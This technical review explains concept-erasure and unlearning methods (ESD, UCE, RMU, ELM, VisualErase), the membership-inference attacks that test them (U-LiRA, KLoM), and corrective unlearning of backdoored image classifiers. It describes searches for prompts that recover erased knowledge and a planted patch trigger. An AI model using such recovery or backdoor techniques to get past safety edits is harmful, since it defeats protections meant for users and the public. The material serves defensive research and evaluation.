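Objects were harder to erase cleanly. The researchers made ten ESD-u models, each with a different class erased, and ran an image classifier on 500 pictures of every class from each model. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of its pictures, compared with 78.2% before erasure. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" almost eliminated French horns but reduced accuracy on the other classes to 49.4%. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of the pictures, because ESD sometimes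 removed the crosses but left the building.

### Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, which replaces training with a single calculation. UCE changes only two matrices in each cross-attention layer, *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ. These multiply a word's embedding *c*, the list of numbers that represents the word, to produce a key *W*ₖ*c* and a value *W*ᵥ*c*. The layer compares the key with the features of each part of the image. The better they match, the more of the value it adds to that part.

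To erase an artist, UCE makes the artist's name produce the keys and values of a substitute such as "art". For nudity, the substitute is an empty prompt. Let *E* be the set of words to edit and *P* the set to preserve. For each word *cᵢ* in *E*, the desired output is *vᵢ** = *W*_old *cᵢ**, where *cᵢ** is the embedding of its substitute. UCE looks for the matrix *W* that minimises

Σ_E ‖*Wcᵢ* − *vᵢ**‖² + Σ_P ‖*Wcⱼ* − *W*_old *cⱼ*‖².

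The first sum measures how far the edited words are from their substitutes, and the second how far the preserved words have moved. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*W* = (Σ_E *vᵢ** *cᵢ*ᵀ + Σ_P *W*_old *cⱼcⱼ*ᵀ)(Σ_E *cᵢcᵢ*ᵀ + Σ_P *cⱼcⱼ*ᵀ)⁻¹.

The calculation takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues use the same formula, with different targets, to balance the genders and races of the people the model draws for professions such as "doctor".

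UCE can also affect words that are on neither list, as a small example shows. Suppose embeddings have two entries, and *W*_old is the single row (1, 0), so a word's output is its first entry. The word to erase is (1, 0), with an output of 1, and its substitute has an output of 0. The word to preserve is (0.6, 0.8), with an output of 0.6. The formula gives *W* = (0, 0.75), which changes the erased word's output to exactly 0 and keeps the preserved word's at exactly 0.6. But an unlisted word at (0, 1) now has an output of 0.75 instead of 0.

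Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, so a short list of words leaves much of *W* undetermined, and the matrix in the formula has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which develops a sparse version of UCE, gives the objective with a third term that helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse exists. Like LEACE, UCE finds the exact solution to a least-squares problem, but nobody has proved that this solution leaves the model unable to draw the concept.

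UCE did better than ESD-u on the same ten objects. After UCE, the classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while its accuracy on the others rose slightly to 79.8%, even though the researchers had listed no words to preserve. The exception was "garbage truck", which the classifier still recognised in 14.8% of pictures after UCE and 10.4% after ESD-u.

It could also erase many artists at once, up to a limit. The table shows what happened to pictures of everyday scenes. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and FID measures how much the pictures, as a group, differ from real photographs.

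| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

UCE was less effective against nudity, reducing the number of flagged images by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. In the earlier ESD experiments, ESD-u reduced the number by 83% with the same detector and the same number of benchmark prompts, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare.

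Researchers still use both methods as baselines. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should change. A baseline in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD to these models by applying the reversed guidance to the velocity.

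### Representation misdirection

RMU changes a language model's activations on hazardous text. Li and colleagues developed it along with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need and left out anything they judged too sensitive to publish. The researchers tested unlearning only on biosecurity and cybersecurity because they were unsure whether the benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the drawbacks.

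Before training starts, RMU picks a random vector *u* of length one and keeps it fixed. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations of the model being edited at a chosen layer for text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) those of the frozen original. RMU minimises

mean of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c* · *u*‖² over the forget text + α · mean of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² over the retain text.

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards the single point *c* · *u*, where *c* is a number that sets the point's distance from zero. The later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless vector whatever the hazardous text was about. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

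The right value of *c* depends on the model and the layer, because activations can be much larger in some layers than in others. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a later version, Adaptive RMU, that sets *c* according to the size of the activations on the forget text.

The forget text for biosecurity came from research papers, and the forget text for cybersecurity came from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues first collected retain text on related but harmless topics, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on related material could reteach the model the forgotten knowledge.

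The first version of the method, called CUT, used a calculated target instead of a random one. Li and colleagues gave the original model the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a keyword, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. CUT then moved the activations on hazardous text in the direction of that difference. The initial 2024 results compare CUT with SCRUB and SSD on Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The other tests, including MMLU, which covers general knowledge, have four answer options per question, so guessing gives 25%.

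| Test | No unlearning | CUT | SCRUB | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5% | 29.3% | 45.2% | 55.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 38.4% | 34.0% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 53.7% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.09 | 5.48 |

SCRUB and SSD removed less of the hazardous knowledge and damaged general knowledge more. Neither was designed to remove a whole field of knowledge, and SCRUB's full retain set would be almost all of the language model's training data.

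Li and colleagues report that RMU, with its random target, also reduced Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B to near chance accuracy on both subjects. They then trained linear probes at every layer to pick the correct answer, using half of the questions for training and half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance.

The main side effect was the loss of harmless knowledge in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B kept its general knowledge of biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security. The choice of retain text probably contributed, since general encyclopedia articles do little to preserve the model's knowledge of viruses. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the loss to the random push, which disturbs all the features of an activation alike, and proposes a selective one.

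### Erasure of Language Memory

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, object that RMU does not specify what the edited model should write. An edited model may answer a question about viruses with gibberish, which makes the removal obvious and the model unpleasant to use. Their method, ELM, therefore specifies the output the model should produce, using the same contrast between a novice and an expert as CUT.

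For each piece of hazardous text, ELM calculates the original model's probabilities for the next token three times: with no added prompt, after a prompt that describes the writer as a novice in the field (*c*₊), and after one that describes an expert (*c*₋). The target probability of token *xₜ*, given the text before it, is proportional to

P(*xₜ* | text) · [P(*xₜ* | *c*₊, text) / P(*xₜ* | *c*₋, text)]^η.

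Suppose only two words could come next, a technical term with probability 0.6 and a vague word with probability 0.4. After the expert prompt, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice prompt they are 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives target probabilities of 0.09 and 0.91, so the technical term is even less likely than after the novice prompt. In terms of log probabilities, ELM adds a multiple of the novice prediction minus the expert prediction to the original prediction, much as ESD subtracts a multiple of the guidance direction.

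ELM trains the model to match this target on the forget text and to match the original model's probabilities on the retain text. For smaller models, it adds a fluency term, which trains the model on longer passages generated from the target distribution. ELM keeps the original weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters in the early layers. Each adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. A developer would have to merge the adapters into the weights before publishing the model, because otherwise anyone could remove them.

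In 2024, Gandikota and colleagues applied ELM to several models and ran RMU for comparison. The last column is the perplexity that a second language model assigned to the edited model's text about the erased subject. Lower values mean the text was more predictable to the second model.

| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
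| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM, no fluency term | 32.7% | 27.5% | 78.8% | 5.1 |

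On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU removed about the same amount of knowledge, and ELM's main advantage was more fluent text. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM removed much more and preserved more general knowledge, but its text had higher perplexity than RMU's. RMU's weak removal on this model may be due to its settings, since Li and colleagues had developed it on other models. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

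An edited model can produce fluent text that doesn't make sense. Gandikota and colleagues asked the edited Zephyr-7B a legitimate scientific question about how the genomes of two virus families affect vaccine development. Its response included "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and a statement that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue. They acknowledge that ELM weakens knowledge of neighbouring subjects and that its text is sometimes incoherent.

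Ablation tests measured what each part of the method contributed. Without the retain term, Zephyr-7B scored 23.6% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. Without the fluency term, perplexity rose to 29.8. Replacing the novice-expert target with a random one left biosecurity accuracy at 57.9%, so removing the biosecurity knowledge depended on the contrast between the novice and expert prompts.

ELM reduced a Llama-2 model's score on multiple-choice questions about the Harry Potter novels from 66.4% to 38.3%, while its MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. RMU reduced the Harry Potter score only to 51.0%, although the researchers say a more thorough search for settings might improve this result. They also searched for text that would make an ELM-edited model answer a dangerous question when added to it, but found none in 5,000 steps. The search uses the model's gradients, so it requires access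 to the weights.

### Sparse features and paired images

Some later methods change individual features of a model's activations. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) removes knowledge by holding selected features at chosen values (clamping) when certain conditions are met. It tests forgetting on the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP.

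The paper contrasts this approach with RMU, which needs compute-intensive gradient calculations and changes the weights in ways that are hard to interpret. A clamp is easier to inspect but, like LEACE, leaves the original weights intact. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* applies sparse features to image generators, where they help detect whether a concept is present.

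*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) applies an idea similar to RMU's to the text encoder of an image generator. It changes weights only in the encoder's first block to steer the representations in its last block. Like UCE, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates its edit in closed form, but it uses activations recorded during denoising instead of word embeddings. For language models, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a null-space projection to separate forgetting from general ability, and reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU.

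ESD and UCE both act on the link between a word and what the model draws. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can still be able to draw a concept after that link is gone. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to produce it, and places ESD and UCE in the first group.

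VisualErase uses pairs of images to specify what the model should draw in place of the concept. For each source image that shows the concept, an image editor makes a counterpart without it and keeps the rest of the scene. For example, a painting in Van Gogh's style becomes a realistic picture with the same layout, and a celebrity's face becomes that of an invented person.

Let *z* be the compressed source image and *z*′ its counterpart. VisualErase adds noise ε to the source to get *zₜ* = *aₜz* + *sₜ*ε, where *aₜ* and *sₜ* set the amounts of image and noise at step *t*. Ordinary training would teach the network to predict ε, which leads back to the source. VisualErase chooses the prediction that would lead to the counterpart:

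(*zₜ* − *aₜz*′) / *sₜ* = ε + (*aₜ*/*sₜ*)(*z* − *z*′).

The second term removes the unwanted content where the two images differ. It is zero where they match, so the network predicts the noise as usual there. VisualErase trains the network to make this prediction both with the source image's prompt and with an empty one, so that the concept should disappear even without a prompt that mentions it. To limit side effects, it also trains the network to match the original model's predictions on the counterparts.

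Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase on Stable Diffusion 1.4. To erase Van Gogh's style, they used 1,000 pairs made from 100 source images. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the style in 76% of the original model's pictures, 2% after ESD and none after VisualErase. They then tried seven ways of recovering the style, six that search for other prompts or embeddings and one that uses no text. The most successful recovered it in 60% of cases after ESD and in none after VisualErase. For one celebrity, the highest recovery rate after VisualErase was 8%, and for nudity it was 0.1%. In the Van Gogh test, FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7 and the CLIP score barely changed. Unlike ESD and UCE, VisualErase requires the developer to first collect images that show the unwanted concept.

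## Can an unlearned model be told from one that never saw the data?

SCRUB and SSD remove specific training examples, so they can be tested with the membership game, in which an examiner tries to distinguish an example the model has forgotten from one it never trained on. Concept erasure usually lacks this test.

Hayes and colleagues assume that the examiner knows the training procedure and the unlearning method and has access to similar data. Few real attackers would know so much, but someone who asks a company to delete a medical record wants protection from capable attackers too.

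### Why one rule for all examples misses exposed ones

The SCRUB and SSD papers report membership scores from attacks that apply one rule to every image, such as a cut-off on the model's loss. Hayes and colleagues call these population attacks. These attacks can miss exposed images because some images are much easier to classify than others.

Suppose the forget set contains two photographs of dogs. One is typical, and models that never saw it give the correct label a probability of 0.9. The other is unusual, and models that never saw it give the correct label only 0.6. After unlearning, the model gives the correct label 0.6 for the typical dog, because it has forgotten too much, and 0.9 for the unusual dog, because it has forgotten too little.

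The unlearned model and the models that never saw the photographs both average 0.75. Each gives one photograph 0.6 and the other 0.9, so no single cut-off can do better than guessing. An examiner with a separate rule for each photograph would be right every time, because the unlearned model's two values are swapped.

### How U-LiRA fits a rule to each example

To find the right rule for an example, the examiner trains many "shadow" models and records how they treat it. This idea comes from LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022 for ordinary membership inference. U-LiRA, the version for unlearning, works as follows:

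1. Train many models on random samples of the data, so that some include the example and others don't.
2. Run the unlearning method on models that trained on the example, with the example in the forget set.
3. Record the probability *p* that each model gives the correct label, and rescale it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which makes the scores closer to a normal distribution.
4. Fit one normal curve to the scores from models that forgot the example and another to the scores from models that never saw it.
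5. Find the score *s* of the model under examination and compare the heights of the two curves at *s*.

If *f*(*s*) is the height of the "forgotten" curve and *n*(*s*) the height of the "never seen" curve, the estimated probability that the model has forgotten the example is

*f*(*s*) / (*f*(*s*) + *n*(*s*)).

For the unusual dog, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become scores of about 2.2 and 0.4. Suppose the two curves have those means and each has a standard deviation of 0.6. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.87 has a score of 1.9, and the formula returns 95%.

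The shadow models must go through the same unlearning method, with the same settings, as the model being tested. *WARP* (2025) therefore describes U-LiRA as an adaptive attack, one that adjusts to each unlearning method. U-LiRA needs only the outputs of the model being tested, but it requires a lot of computation.

### The first version, in the SCRUB paper

Kurmanji and colleagues believed they were the first to adapt LiRA to unlearning. They trained 256 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ran each unlearning method on 10,000 forget sets per network. Each forget set contained 200 images from one class. For every image in that class, they selected 256 models that had unlearned it and 256 that had never been trained on it.

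The main measure was how many forgotten images the attacker could identify while wrongly flagging very few others. Average accuracy can hide this exposure. An attacker that recognises 20 of 200 images with certainty and guesses on the other 180 has an expected accuracy of only 55%.

SCRUB resisted the attack better than the other methods, and NegGrad+ also did well. The comparison used only five target models per method. The networks had also trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips), so they had memorised more than a modern classifier would.

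### Results on CIFAR-10

Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou, who co-wrote the SCRUB paper, worked on the broader test that Hayes and colleagues published in 2024. The team also trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, again without augmentation, and these reached 73% test accuracy. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, each with 200 images from one class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half shadow models and half targets. For each image, 128 shadow models had unlearned it and 128 had never been trained on it.

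The comparison covered seven methods:

- SCRUB
- NegGrad+
- gradient ascent on the forget set
- fine-tuning on the retain set
- EU-k
- CF-k, which resembles EU-k but fine-tunes the last layers instead of retraining them from scratch
- SPARSITY, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero

Hayes and colleagues tuned each method's settings and discarded runs that failed the method's own criteria for success. They also ran the best population attack they could find, which was the basic one from the SCRUB paper. This attack had an advantage over U-LiRA because it was trained on the target model's own outputs for labelled examples.

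Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or SPARSITY, the two strongest methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which made unlearning look nearly successful. Against these methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. If the population attack scored 54%, for example, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. Both methods still removed much of the original exposure, but less than the usual population attack suggested.

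The methods ranked similarly under both attacks. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this agreement to justify using attacks that need less compute to test whether an addition improves an existing method. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but such attacks cannot show how much protection the best method gives.

Averages also hid differences between images. Every method reduced the exposure of some forgotten images and increased that of others, though CF-k barely changed it for most images. When Hayes and colleagues repeated the SCRUB test on two other classes, SCRUB again lowered the risk in general, but the attack still identified some images with high confidence.

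Even U-LiRA can underestimate exposure. It fits normal curves to the scores, which works badly if unlearning makes their distribution skewed or two-peaked. For one CIFAR-10 image, U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time, and a more flexible curve raised this to 55.6%. In an artificial example with a two-peaked distribution, the same change raised accuracy from about 58% to nearly 80%.

### Exposure of the examples that stay

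Unlearning can also affect people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on retained images before and after unlearning. The estimated probability of membership rose for more than half of them after SCRUB and after SPARSITY, and for nearly 70% after NegGrad+. This is probably because these methods train further on the retain set, which can increase memorisation.

These shares count every increase, however small. Random variation alone would raise the estimate for about half of the images, so a share only slightly above half is less convincing than the result for NegGrad+. However, a separate test gave a similar result for SCRUB. The examiner had to decide whether an image was retained, forgotten or never seen. Before unlearning, retained and forgotten images had similar scores. In the example that Hayes and colleagues plot, SCRUB moved the forgotten image's scores towards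 those of unseen images. The scores that the same image had when it was retained became easier to separate from both.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) considers an attacker who can query the model before and after unlearning. Its attack on retained data worked better than attacks that used the confidence of only one of the two models. If a company updates a public model after each deletion request, anyone who saved the earlier outputs can compare them with the new ones.

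### A language model with planted text

Training hundreds of large language models for such a test would cost too much, so Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned only one, Google's PaLM 2 S. They trained it on 1,000 ordinary examples of prompts and responses and 300 examples they had written: 100 random strings, 100 invented items of personal information, such as a salary, and 100 false or adversarial answers. The model memorised all 300.

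They then tried to remove one group at a time, using either gradient ascent on the forget set or further training on the retain set. They left out SCRUB because a poor result might have been unfair to a method designed for a different setting. For each test they fine-tuned 20 models with the planted text and 20 without it, and used ten of each as shadow models. So few models give only a rough estimate of each curve.

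U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher for the personal information and the false answers. For the random strings, it dropped sharply after two epochs of further training on the retain set. It then climbed back to its original level because the model had begun to assign the strings unusually low probabilities, which made them identifiable.

### Why a single stopping point fails

The random strings show why the length of unlearning matters, and CIFAR-10 images also change at different speeds. If the model's output matches a retrained model's after two epochs for the typical dog and after six for the unusual dog, stopping at either point leaves one of them exposed. Stopping after four exposes both, because the model has forgotten the typical dog too much and the unusual dog too little.

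SCRUB's rewinding procedure doesn't solve this problem, because it matches only the average error on the forgotten images to the average error on held-out images. In the tests by Hayes and colleagues, U-LiRA still found exposed images even though the SCRUB runs had already passed a filter based on the same condition.

Hayes and colleagues also tried unlearning each random string in PaLM 2 only until its probability fell to the average for models that had never seen it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling after they were dropped from unlearning, probably because the model was learning to give *any* random string a low probability. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

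Whether an attack detects a person's data after unlearning may also depend on chance. Hayes and colleagues used SCRUB to unlearn the same image in 100 models, changing only the order of the training batches. U-LiRA's average estimate for the image was above 90%, but it wrongly classified the image as never seen in ten of the models.

*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) ran an attack after every epoch of SCRUB. Attack accuracy rose over time on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, and Texas-100, a dataset of hospital records. It fluctuated on MUFAC, a dataset of face photographs. Running SCRUB for longer is therefore not a safe way to make up for incomplete forgetting.

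Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call the underlying difficulty the missing targets problem. SCRUB's objective doesn't specify how far to push each output. When they tracked the model's outputs on individual CIFAR-10 images during a SCRUB run, many came close to the retrained models' outputs and then moved past them.

As an experiment, they supplied the missing targets by training the original model to match the outputs of a model retrained without the forget set, on both the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Images that reached their targets now usually stayed there, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning can imitate a retrained model if it has the right targets. The matching itself used less than 5% of the computation of full retraining.

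In practice there is no retrained model to copy, so Georgiev and colleagues predict the targets from how earlier models behaved when trained on different subsets of the data. They call this method Datamodel Matching (DMM). Their main results required training 20,000 such models in advance, although they report that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. This much training makes sense only if the model's owner expects many deletion requests.

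### Comparing distributions with KLoM

U-LiRA can miss damage that unlearning does to a model as a whole. If unlearning ruins a model so badly that it gives the same output for every image, forgotten images look just like unseen ones, and the attack's accuracy is 50%. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the shadow models that had never seen an image had also been through unlearning on other images, so damage common to both groups of shadow models cancels out. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent could bring the attack's accuracy to nearly 50% just by reducing accuracy on validation images by about 20%.

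Georgiev and colleagues propose a measure called KLoM ("KL divergence of margins") that compares unlearned models with retrained ones. A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. For each image, they calculate the margins from 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned models and sort each group into 20 bins. The image's score is the KL divergence KL(*r* ‖ *u*), where *r* and *u* are the shares of retrained and unlearned models in each bin. Lower scores are better. If a group has no models in a bin, they replace the zero with 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12.

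They calculate the KLoM score separately for forgotten, retained and validation images, so a ruined model scores badly even if its forgotten images can't be picked out. They report both the average and the 95th percentile, which shows how the method performs on the images it handles worst. KLoM needs about 100 unlearning runs, compared with thousands for U-LiRA, and doesn't assume normal distributions. But its score depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins, and it describes the method's behaviour over many runs, whereas U-LiRA also gives a result for each target model.

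SCRUB did much worse than DMM on this measure. On a forget set of 100 related images, Georgiev and colleagues looked for learning rates that kept the 85th-percentile score below 6 for all of the forgotten, retained and validation images. They consider 6 the highest value close to reasonable unlearning. For SCRUB, the learning rates that met this limit spanned less than a factor of ten. At higher percentiles, SCRUB didn't score particularly well at any learning rate. They also report that the earlier methods they compared, including SCRUB, often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

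This standard is harder to meet than resisting U-LiRA, and SCRUB can do relatively well on one and badly on the other. It is also closer to the definition of unlearning, which requires the whole model to resemble a retrained one.

### Which examples are hard to forget

An example's memorisation score measures how much its presence in the training data changes the model's output on that example. A typical photograph of a dog has a low score because the model can learn to recognise it from other photographs of dogs, while a mislabelled or unusual photograph tends to have a high score. The higher the score, the more unlearning has to change the model's output on that example.

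Memorisation scores alone are not enough to predict a retrained model's outputs when the forgotten examples resemble one another. For random forget sets, Georgiev and colleagues found that these scores worked about as well as a fuller record of how training examples affect each other. For related images the predictions were worse, particularly for the hardest images. If a request covers 100 images of dogs facing the same way, each image has helped the model to recognise the others, so removing them together has a larger effect than the individual scores suggest.

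Georgiev and colleagues built such sets by finding groups of CIFAR-10 images with similar influence on the model. The table shows overall accuracy after unlearning. For SCRUB, they used the settings that gave the lowest 99th-percentile KLoM score on the forget set.

| Forget set | Retrained | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| 100 random images | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| 10 related images, group A | 88.5% | 88.3% |
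| 100 related images, group A | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| 10 related images, group B | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| 100 related images, group B | 88.4% | 81.6% |

SCRUB lost almost no accuracy on the random sets but more than six percentage points on each set of 100 related images, only 0.2% of the training data. This is probably partly because the settings were chosen using only the forgotten images. DMM's accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% on all the CIFAR-10 sets, slightly above the retrained model's, so it doesn't reproduce retraining exactly either.

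Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 with gradient ascent, alone or combined with descent on the retain set. When the forget set contained the most influential images, none of their runs showed any sign of unlearning. With ten random images, a few runs seemed to succeed, but only someone who had already seen the KLoM scores could have chosen the right learning rate and stopping time. Publishing the best of many runs on a small random set can therefore make a method look more dependable than it is.

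### The first NeurIPS unlearning competition

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, held its first unlearning competition in 2023. Entrants received a trained model and the retain, forget and validation sets. According to Hayes and colleagues, many of the top entries were variations on CF-k and EU-k.

*Deep Unlearn* later tested seven high-ranking entries alongside 11 other methods, including SCRUB, on five image datasets and two kinds of network. It tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and ran U-LiRA on those that had withstood a population attack. Two competition entries, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, resisted U-LiRA and performed consistently across datasets. But the competition's best-performing method was less reliable on other datasets and networks.

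The three methods recommended in the benchmark as reliable baselines also include ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, with well-chosen settings, but not SCRUB. These results make it less likely that SCRUB's lead in the earlier U-LiRA tests holds generally, since those tests used one dataset, one network design and forget sets drawn from a single class.

### The missing tests of SSD

Little or no published work seems to have tested SSD with U-LiRA or KLoM. Neither Hayes and colleagues nor Georgiev and colleagues included it, and *Deep Unlearn* covers 18 methods, including the older Fisher forgetting, but not SSD. *The Unseen Threat* tests both SCRUB and SSD, but it looks for traces of forgotten images in the model's response to slightly altered copies of them. Although Foster and colleagues call membership inference a key measure of unlearning, the scores they report come from a population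 attack.

SSD should be one of the easier methods to test, because each unlearning run is fast and most of the computation would go into training the shadow models. It has no stopping point to choose, but its threshold α raises a similar problem because SSD applies it to each weight's average importance over the forget set. The weights that store one unusual photograph may matter little to the other 199 images, so their average importance could fall below the threshold and SSD would leave them unchanged. U-LiRA would be much more likely to detect that photograph than a population attack, which could easily miss it.

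## Does unlearning undo the damage of corrupted training data?

Although SSD lacks a rigorous membership test, several groups have tested how well it repairs models trained on bad data. These tests check whether the model gives correct answers, not whether an observer can tell which examples it trained on.

Suppose someone adds photographs to a classifier's training data, each with a small white patch in one corner and the label "aeroplane". The trained model works normally on ordinary pictures but labels any picture with the patch "aeroplane". Researchers call this a backdoor and the patch its trigger. Unlearning succeeds if the model classifies a ship with the patch as a ship and still classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

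The model's owner usually knows less about which data to remove than in a deletion request. People who want their data deleted can identify it, but an attacker doesn't reveal which images are poisoned. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, which gave the problem its name, assumes that the owner has carefully inspected a random part of the training data. The bad examples found there become the forget set, and the others remain undetected in the retain set.

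### Why retraining stops being the ideal

Suppose a model's owner finds 400 of 500 poisoned images and retrains from scratch without them. The new model has never been trained on the 400, so by the usual definition it has unlearned them perfectly. But it can learn the same backdoor from the other 100. SCRUB and fine-tuning have the same weakness because they also train on the retain set, which still includes those 100 images.

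More computation doesn't solve this problem, because the owner has to work out from a sample what the rest of the bad data did to the model. That may be impossible if the sample is small and the manipulation is subtle. For example, an attacker may have changed only a few of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image.

The researchers therefore use a different standard. They measure corrected accuracy, which is the share of new, affected images (such as test images with the trigger) that the model labels correctly, and retain accuracy, which is the same share for unaffected test images. The ideal is a model retrained without *any* of the bad data. An experimenter who planted the bad data can train such a model, but an owner who has found only some of it can't.

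### A backdoor and a confusion between classes

For the backdoor test, the researchers took 500 training images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (1% of the data), whitened 0.3% of the pixels in each image, and relabelled the images as class zero. For the confusion test, they swapped labels as in the SCRUB experiments, between half the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (5,000 images, 10% of the data) and half the maples and oaks in CIFAR-100 (500 images, 1%). They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the bad images.

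Retraining did not remove the backdoor even with 80% of the poisoned images identified. That left 100 poisoned images, 0.2% of the training data. A separate test with 100 poisoned images in total showed the same pattern, so even that few can create a working backdoor. On the confusion test, retraining improved steadily as the researchers identified more of the wrong labels.

SSD restored correct answers on images with the trigger when given only 10% of the poisoned images (50 images), but retain accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. On the confusion test, SSD gave no improvement over the original model, whatever share of the corrupted images it was given, and retain accuracy still fell by 1.6 and 5.4 points.

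SCRUB removed the backdoor only when given most of the poisoned images, and even then only with certain settings. On the confusion test, it improved gradually as the share of mislabelled images identified rose, though fine-tuning did better. This is consistent with its earlier success when Kurmanji and colleagues gave it every mislabelled image. SCRUB barely changed retain accuracy in most cases, but lowered it by 3.3 points on the CIFAR-10 confusion test.

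SCRUB did much better against a backdoor in PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue labelled as containing cancer or not. The researchers had predicted this, because SCRUB pushes the model away from a wrong answer, which leads to the right one when there are only two classes. With ten classes, eight of the other nine answers are also wrong. SSD also worked on PCam when a small share of the poisoned images had been identified, while retraining again needed most of them to be identified.

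SSD's results depended heavily on its settings. For each share of the corrupted data that had been identified, the researchers tried 50 combinations and chose the one that best balanced validation accuracy against the proportion of forget-set predictions that changed. Each SSD run took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 16.9 for SCRUB and 49.9 for retraining, but running SSD 50 times takes longer than retraining once.

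### Concentrated and spread-out damage

To explain why SSD removed the backdoor but not the confusion, the researchers examined the ratios SSD uses to select weights. In the backdoored model, a few weights were around 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retain set. In the confused model, no ratio reached 200. A backdoor links one visual pattern to one label, so a few weights may be enough to store it. Learning to confuse cats with dogs probably changes weights throughout the network, and SSD can't dampen them all without damaging other abilities.

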